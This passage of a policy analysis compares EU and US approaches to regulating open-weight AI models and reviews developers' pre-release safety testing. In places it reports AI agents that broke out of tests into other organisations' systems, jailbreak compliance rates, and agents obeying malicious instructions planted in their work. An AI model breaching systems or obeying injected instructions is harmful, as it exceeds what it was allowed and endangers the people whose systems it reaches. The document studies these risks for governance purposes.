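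The safety chapter requires developers to keep watching for risks after release. For open weights, the Code suggests methods that do not require access to users' requests, such as collecting feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, following public forums and code repositories, and supporting outside research. Developers may find a popular modified version with no safeguards this way, but they are unlikely to find a criminal who runs the model privately.

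The Code therefore relies more on what the developer does before publication. Safeguards must be robust enough for the planned release method, and the Code mentions fine-tuning attacks among the things they should withstand. Developers can restrict access at first and withhold the weights. They may proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. To judge that risk honestly for open weights, they have to assume that fine-tuning will defeat the safeguards.

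The Code's security rules require developers to protect a model's weights against theft only until they publish them. Developers also don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, because a thief would gain little. That is sensible for a single model, but it means an open release can lower the security the Code requires for other models.

The Code lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. It does not prohibit open release above 10²⁵ FLOP or require the Commission's permission. The Commission can object, but its objection has full effect only if made before publication.

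### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or giving it a misleading answer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had only 36 people just before these powers took effect.

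Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two groups of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had not published the training summary or answered its informal questions. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none.

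The copyright requests matter more to most open-weight developers, because the training summary and copyright policy are the only Article 53 duties that still apply to qualifying open-source models. The Commission has not named the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received requests. As of 6 December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a formal investigation, order or fine against a named open-weight developer under these powers.

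The most prominent cases concern closed models that escaped from tests. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said it had only requested information so far and was assessing the replies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act, which exempts research, covers these incidents. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the companies may still have failed to assess risk properly during internal research.

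In September, after reports of further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models. A recall could work well against a closed model, but it would not reach copies of open weights that people had already downloaded. A fine would still deter the next careless release if the company has assets or customers in Europe.

The duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. Until then, the Commission can demand a risk assessment of a frontier model, but a city can score welfare claimants without meeting any of the Act's high-risk requirements, whether its model is open or closed. National authorities will enforce most of these requirements,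 and they may need the extra time. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025.

### A game with a threshold and a penalty

An exemption for open-source models could encourage companies to open models they would otherwise keep closed. Qiu and colleagues study this incentive with a mathematical game between a developer of a general model and a specialist that fine-tunes it for a particular market. A regulator first sets an openness threshold θ and a penalty p, the cost of the duties a developer avoids by meeting the threshold.

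The developer and the specialist bargain over a revenue share, δ. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, from ω = 0 (closed) to ω = 1 (weights, code, data and everything else available to all). Finally, the specialist decides how far to improve the model's performance from its starting level, α₀, to a final level, α₁. Revenue equals final performance. The payoffs are:

Developer: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

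Specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

The developer pays p only if ω is below θ. Opening a model improves the developer's reputation, at a rate of ε, but reduces the revenue the developer can earn from it. The α₀ω term is the cost of documenting and releasing the model safely. The cost of running the model, c, moves from the developer to the specialist as the model becomes more open. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper as openness increases and prohibitively expensive as ω approaches zero.

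The solution works backwards from the specialist's decision. The specialist's best choice is:

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

The developer anticipates this and chooses the openness that pays best. Without regulation, developers of strong models tend to keep them closed because customers will pay for access, while developers of weaker ones often open them partly so that specialists will improve them. In some cases, however, a developer with a weak model stays closed even though both companies could do better with an open one. The paper gives an example with α₀ = 0.1, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.1:

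| Outcome | No regulation | θ = 0.6, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | About 0 | 0.6 |
| Developer's bargained share, δ | 53% | 97% |
| Final performance | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

The rule makes both companies better off. The 97% share is less extreme than it looks, because it applies only to the 40% of revenue the developer can still charge for. But the developer needs that share to profit from the rule. If it stayed at 53%, the developer would still open the model to avoid the penalty, but its payoff would fall to about 0.023.

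With the share held at 97%, the developer opens the model if the penalty exceeds about 0.035, because it would earn 0.058 from an open model and 0.092 minus the penalty from a closed one. A smaller penalty makes the developer worse off without making the model more open, and a larger one has no further effect because the developer already complies. The paper's general formula puts this cut-off at about 0.195, which contradicts the paper's own example. The formula treats final performance as the same for open and closed models, although the specialist can improve only an open one.

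Raising the threshold makes the model more open only up to a point. If the regulator raised θ to 0.8 and kept the penalty at 0.05, the developer would earn about 0.027 by complying and 0.042 by staying closed, so it would close the model and pay the penalty. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the developer may withdraw from the market. With a stronger starting model, a well-chosen rule can still increase openness and help the specialist, but it leaves the developer worse off.

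These results depend heavily on the assumption that nobody can fine-tune a closed model. Some companies sell fine-tuning through their own interfaces, so specialists may gain less from open weights than they do in the game. The game also has only one developer, whereas real companies may publish weights to take customers from a rival. Most importantly, it counts more openness and better performance as good for society but leaves out the harm that misuse does to everyone else, a limitation that Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. The game can therefore help governments work out how to encourage openness, but not which models they should want open.

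In the AI Act, the licence conditions are the threshold, and the penalty for not meeting them is the cost of documentation and a representative. That cost is probably small compared with the revenue from a successful closed model, so the exemption is unlikely to persuade the model's owner to publish the weights. It is more likely to influence a company that has already decided to release a model's weights and is choosing between a restrictive licence and a permissive one. Above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, this incentive disappears because the developer has the same duties under any licence.

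## The US government's test of added risk, 2024 to 2025

The US government began by asking how much danger open weights add to what already exists, whereas the EU uses training compute to decide which models need the strictest checks. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined dual-use foundation models as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks included automating cyberattacks and helping non-experts make biological weapons.

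The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, that July.

### Collect, evaluate, act

The NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or simply promoting openness, and chose monitoring. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A ban would have made the missing evidence harder to gather, because outside researchers would have had fewer models to study.

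The NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter sets out a cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each, and list possible responses in advance. They would consider intervening once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The responses ranged from better spam filters to pre-release licensing and a ban on publishing certain weights. The NTIA wanted significant evidence before any restriction on weights, and warned that such restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones.

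The NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. It suggested tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Officials could test the closed model and use that time to prepare. Stability AI, which publishes open models, told the agency that the runway had shrunk from about 28 months for GPT-2 to between eight and ten months for GPT-3.5. Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap on prominent benchmarks at less than a year, which leaves very little time to test a model, agree that it is dangerous and pass a law.

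An appendix to the NTIA report shows what evidence might trigger action, using the example of a model that helps someone in the United States make a weapon. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. In the grid below, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of a specific class, "materials" means restricting the physical ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models through an interface.

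| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
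| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Under the grid, the government would never restrict the weights of a model that enabled only people with doctorates. If a model enabled an average person and the law already controlled the materials tightly, restricting models would be the only option left. The NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left real thresholds to specialists. The grid has no threshold for how often a person must succeed before the model counts as enabling them, and no baseline for how many would have succeeded without it.

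### Six steps, applied to sexual images

NTIA's *Background*, the chapter on method, counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology or smaller models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had proposed a fuller procedure a few months earlier. Its six steps are easiest to follow with one of their own examples, people using AI to make sexual images of others without consent:

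1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Establish the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removals across platforms.
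4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and others can then use it without any skill. The owner of a closed image generator can block such requests, whereas users easily get round safeguards on open ones. Several real incidents had already harmed people.
5. Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so withdrawing them is not feasible. The authorities and hosting sites can still act against models tailored for this purpose and against the images themselves.
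6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Even if every future model were safe, people could still misuse the existing ones, and small or encrypted platforms may not remove the images.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to this risk. Rules that target frontier models address it poorly, because the models responsible are small. The NTIA noted that many image and video models need no more than 10 billion parameters, which puts them outside the executive order's definition. Among text models, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was also too small to meet the definition, yet on several benchmarks it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which did meet it. A rule on what people do with image models, such as the EU's ban on generating these images, suits this harm much better than a compute threshold.

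Kapoor and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they applied the same steps to finding software flaws. They rated the added risk as low because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the new models too, and they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. But they explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That assumption was reasonable in early 2024, but it is much less safe now that AI agents have broken into real organisations during tests and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability.

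Kapoor and colleagues also applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger, though they were not necessarily wrong. The procedure does not weigh risks against the benefits of a release, and it cannot deal with threats that nobody has thought of.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

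Biological weapons are the hardest case for this kind of analysis because nobody can wait for incidents before assessing the risk. Written tests show that models know a lot of biology, but not whether they help beginners do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques. They had to find their own methods and pick the right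 materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The five tasks modelled reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The AI group used the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that usually screen for dangerous requests. The models were closed, but removing the classifiers made the test more relevant to open-weight models, which people can run without any filter.

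Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of AI users than of the other group reached the step. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

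This result is only mildly reassuring. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it is compatible with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

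The trial is even less informative about later models. Most of the models in it were available by June 2025, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before it ended. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology systems make fewer errors in analysing sequences, which was one of the main weaknesses they observed in the trial. People are also becoming better at using AI, and future systems may connect to equipment that automates laboratory work. The trial tested novices, so it cannot show how much a model would help a trained biologist. It also made the job easier in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

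For open weights, the trial is most useful as a rough guide to what later open models could do for a novice. If open models are less than a year behind closed ones in biology as well as on general benchmarks, open models in 2026 should be at least as capable as the closed models in the trial. To learn about the open models of 2027, someone would have to repeat the trial with the closed models of 2026. Even then, it would measure how much risk AI adds beyond that of internet access, not how much one more release adds beyond that of the open models people already have.

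### Small additions that accumulate

That last comparison invites the main objection to marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound into a large one even if each release looks acceptable. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the risk of some harm by 5% over the level left by the previous one. After ten releases, the risk is:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the original level

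The total has risen by about 63%, but a regulator who compared each model with the last would never have seen an increase above 5%. If the regulator had measured every release against the original level and set a limit of 15%, the third release would have exceeded it, because 1.05³ is about 1.16.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework provides a partial reply. Analysts don't have to compare a model only with its immediate predecessor. They can use other baselines, including a hypothetical world in which the developer gives only restricted access. The framework also requires them to consider how defences will change. If better defences cut the risk by 5% after each release, the risk after the ten releases would be about 0.975 times its original level. Open models may also contribute to those defences. But someone has to check that defences are improving as fast as the releases add risk.

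The marginal figure is the right one for deciding whether to block a single release. Blocking the tenth model would prevent only the last 5%, because people have already downloaded the other nine. But a government writing a rule is deciding about all ten releases at once and should look at the total risk. The NTIA accepted some of this when it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. However, its condition that a risk must exceed that of weights already in circulation uses a baseline that rises with every release. A regulator could keep the useful part of the test by fixing the baseline at a particular date and reporting the cumulative increase alongside the marginal one.

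### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration wrote a rising baseline into export law. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on advanced chips and some closed model weights (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The policy, known as the AI Diffusion rule, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, except for companies based in certain allied countries. Open-weight models were exempt, as the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains.

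The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one, even above 10²⁶ FLOP. The reasoning is the same as for the similar exception in the EU's Code of Practice, that there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. One company's decision to publish a model could therefore have lifted the controls on other companies' models. For example, if a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a rival's weaker closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have needed no export licence.

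The contrast with the rule's security requirements was sharp. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) told approved data centres to limit how fast data could leave any system with access to controlled weights. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the data centre had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For weights that fill one terabyte, the cut-off works out at:

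10¹² bytes ÷ (1.58 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

That is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. Yet the same guidelines ended by stating that nothing in them prevented the intentional publication of weights, so a company would have had to guard its model against a slow leak but could still have published the weights itself.

This was less inconsistent than it looks. A developer chooses to publish a model but not to have it stolen, and publication gives the model to researchers, small companies and defenders as well as to the countries or criminal groups that might steal it. BIS judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed its risks for the time being. But the rule exempted open-weight models without testing how dangerous they were, so it would also have exempted a future one that proved far more dangerous. The NTIA had recommended keeping the option to restrict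 such a model, but the rule provided no way to do so.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The control on weights was therefore never tested in practice. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models through a demand to that one company instead of a published threshold.

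### Whether the monitoring took place

The NTIA admitted in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Part of the agency's plan ended in January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests.

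The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, restored some of the monitoring but also encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, because such models are useful to business and research and have influence abroad. It directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed federal AI safety institute, to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks and to study Chinese models in particular. The plan kept the NTIA's first two steps, collecting and evaluating evidence, but set no thresholds for restricting weights.

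CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025, comparing them with four American ones. The best American model did better on almost every test, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. When CAISI used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

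These findings help a company choose a model, since a hijacked agent could expose the company's data or passwords, but they are much less useful for deciding whether publishing the weights adds to the risk of misuse, since users can fine-tune the refusals away. The cyber results are more relevant, because they suggest that DeepSeek's models gave attackers no ability that the best American systems lacked. However, most of those systems were closed, so their owners could watch for abuse and cut off access. CAISI also did not measure what an attacker could do with ordinary software tools and no AI, which Kapoor and colleagues' second step requires.

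Another problem was that the evaluation appeared eight months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. As a Chinese developer, DeepSeek had no duty to submit its weights to an American agency before release. The NTIA proposed testing closed models early to forecast what open models will be able to do. This works only if officials also decide in advance which results would make them act.

More than a year later, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and closed models. They recommend explicit triggers for repeating the comparison after release, because better reasoning or further fine-tuning can make misuse more practical than it was at release. The administration's voluntary review of frontier models has not supplied this comparison, because it excludes open-weight models. The review is also hard for outsiders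 to assess, since Tech Brew reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Neither the Action Plan nor the DeepSeek evaluation set a level of risk at which the government would restrict a model, so neither offered a threshold for the 2026 proposals to restrict Chinese models.

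## What developers disclose and test without a mandate: gpt-oss and Kimi

Without a government threshold, developers have mostly decided for themselves what to test and disclose before they publish a model's weights. OpenAI ran unusually thorough tests on gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October. With K3.1 Pro, it published a rare measurement of how much hacking ability it had removed from the model. If voluntary practice can replace a rule, these releases should be among the best evidence for it.

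### OpenAI's tests of a hostile gpt-oss

OpenAI published two gpt-oss models, the larger with 117 billion parameters. Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated harm by reporting how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all from OpenAI, objected that this covers only the released version, which an attacker can modify. They instead asked whether someone could turn the larger model into one with "High" capability, OpenAI's term for a model that could, for example, give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. They also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models.

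The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in hacking, and made sure that refusals did not hide what either could do. They compared both with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High. In biology, they also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

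The table combines their results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Human benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% for experts | Released version about 0%, because it refuses; modified version above the experts |
| Practical biology knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | All models between the two |
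| Mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | All models lower |
| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | All models lower |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | None | Modified version 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | None | 0% for every model |

The first row is the best argument for testing a modified model, because testing only the released version would have produced a score of zero, which does not measure what the model knows.

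On the multiple-choice test, Wallace and colleagues scored the modified model one point above o3, but o3 scores higher in the model card. The two documents report results for slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a one-point difference probably means little. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran its own biology tests and found the modified model similar to o3 on average and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

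OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field and added little to the biological risk from open models. The comparison was cautious in that the researchers modified their own model but not its rivals, so they underestimated how dangerous the rivals could become. But the second conclusion depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and OpenAI relied on them to show that gpt-oss did not advance the frontier much. This is the rising baseline described in the previous section. Wallace and colleagues warned about it themselves and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

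The researchers compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's, so they could not say how much it added beyond what other open models could do. CAISI later published results from two cyber tests, on which the ordinary version of gpt-oss scored 42.2% and 49.5%, against 36.0% and 35.5% for DeepSeek R1-0528. So gpt-oss may have added more in hacking than in biology. Its failure on every simulated network is a better reason to think the release was safe at the time than any comparison with other models.

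### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI showed its methods to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The review led to improvements, including a new test that used unpublished protocols.

METR (2025) also described the limits of its role. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and it had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI eventually replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Readers therefore cannot check the rule OpenAI used to decide to publish the weights, although they can see many of the results.

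No compute threshold would have required these tests. OpenAI reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the total was:

(2.1 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

gpt-oss was trained with about a third of the compute that the EU sets as its threshold for systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of California's threshold for frontier models. OpenAI was worried enough about the model to put substantial resources into attacking it, but a rule based on these thresholds would not have required such a test.

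### Kimi K3 and the data Moonshot removed

Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights and configuration ten days later. The release added to the dispute over restricting open-weight models. The licence lets people use, modify and share the model, but TechInformed reports that some companies selling access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. That condition would probably disqualify K3 from the EU's lighter duties for open-source models.

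The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, used the ten days to test K3, and on 23 July they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, with partial credit for progress, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model in this field. K3 never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

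Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a threat to small, poorly protected organisations more than to well-defended ones.

K3.1 Pro is the same base model with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. For the open-weight release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding material.

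Moonshot then ran both versions on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, counting a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

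The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the new training had raised the score by 57.5 points and the removal took back only 9.5, about a sixth. An attacker can also keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, then:

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.81, so p ≈ 0.43

At least one of five attempts would then succeed about 94% of the time, more often than the unfiltered version did in three attempts. In practice, extra attempts help less because some tasks are much harder than others. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. But a model that already succeeds four times out of five does not need many more attempts.

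Maier praises Moonshot for publishing the comparison but notes that outsiders cannot check a score on an internal test. Moonshot disclosed nothing about the training data, compute or architecture changes. It did not want open weights to extend the limits of cyber capability, and it justified the release mainly by writing that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that nobody has reviewed for years. Staying behind public closed models is a clear principle for deciding when to release a model, but Moonshot alone decided whether K3.1 Pro met it.

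### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI has independently measured the same delay. In July 2026, it estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

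The delay is less reassuring because the open-weight models cost less to run. A long attempt on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Claude.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the delay has broadly held, and the result roughly fits Moonshot's account of where its model stood. But people can now do much more with open weights. In June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Mythos 5. By November, anyone could download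 a model that performed about as well on these three tests.

This delay is the "policymaking runway" that the NTIA wanted officials to track. Four to seven months is long enough to fix some software flaws but too short to pass a law, so a release rule has to establish beforehand the power to require a test and the result that would stop a release.

A rule could also lengthen the delay by requiring every developer to offer a new model only through its own service for three months before publishing the weights. The current delay of four to seven months would then become seven to ten months, about what it was in 2025. Moonshot currently waits ten to twelve days. That was long enough for a preliminary government test of K3, but AISI published its comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 about five weeks after the weights were released. A three-month wait would delay researchers and small companies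 but would not permanently forbid anything. It would work only if the leading Chinese developers complied, because one early release of a strong model would end the wait for everyone.

### What most other developers publish

OpenAI and Moonshot are not typical. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It checked each family's evaluations against four criteria, each an approach suited to the particular risks of open weights. One family met all four, and most met none. The number that met none is more worrying than the number that fell short of four, since a developer could miss the full score through a single omission. These results don't show how many of the 37 families were dangerous,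 and some may have been too weak to justify a thorough evaluation.

Documentation is far more common than good evaluation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It recorded whether each had a model card, a licence and an acceptable-use policy, and searched the cards for safety terms from a list based on a US government standard.

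| Item | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| Stated licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific information | 75.2% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 21.2% |

The 75.2% figure overstates how much people can learn, because a keyword search cannot distinguish a test result from a disclaimer. Chae and colleagues found that many cards give only a general warning that a model may produce harmful content, and don't describe any test, how the model failed or under what conditions. Cards also rarely state in a standard way which other models' output was used in training, so a company building on a model cannot tell where the model's refusal behavior came from or whether it inherited another model's faults.

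The amount of safety documentation had almost no relationship with the number of downloads. It depended on the developer, and Meta and Google used more of the terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. This is evidence against the hope that users will demand better documentation as a model becomes popular.

Use policies also have a legal weakness. Permissive software licences such as Apache 2.0 grant broad rights to use and modify a work, which leaves little room for a separate policy that forbids some uses. Chae and colleagues doubt that courts would enforce such a policy unless the developer wrote it into the licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a usage policy, so its policy has this weakness.

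The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades whole companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Anthropic received the highest grade, and OpenAI led in risk assessment. DeepSeek and Mistral, two of the best-known publishers of open weights, failed, as did xAI. Mistral came last, although it had signed the EU's Code of Practice. A company's grade is weak evidence about any one release, but Mistral's suggests that a promise to follow a code is a poor substitute for checking whether the company keeps it.

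### Safeguards that survive publication

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is still the most promising alternative, but OpenAI and Moonshot had only limited success with it.

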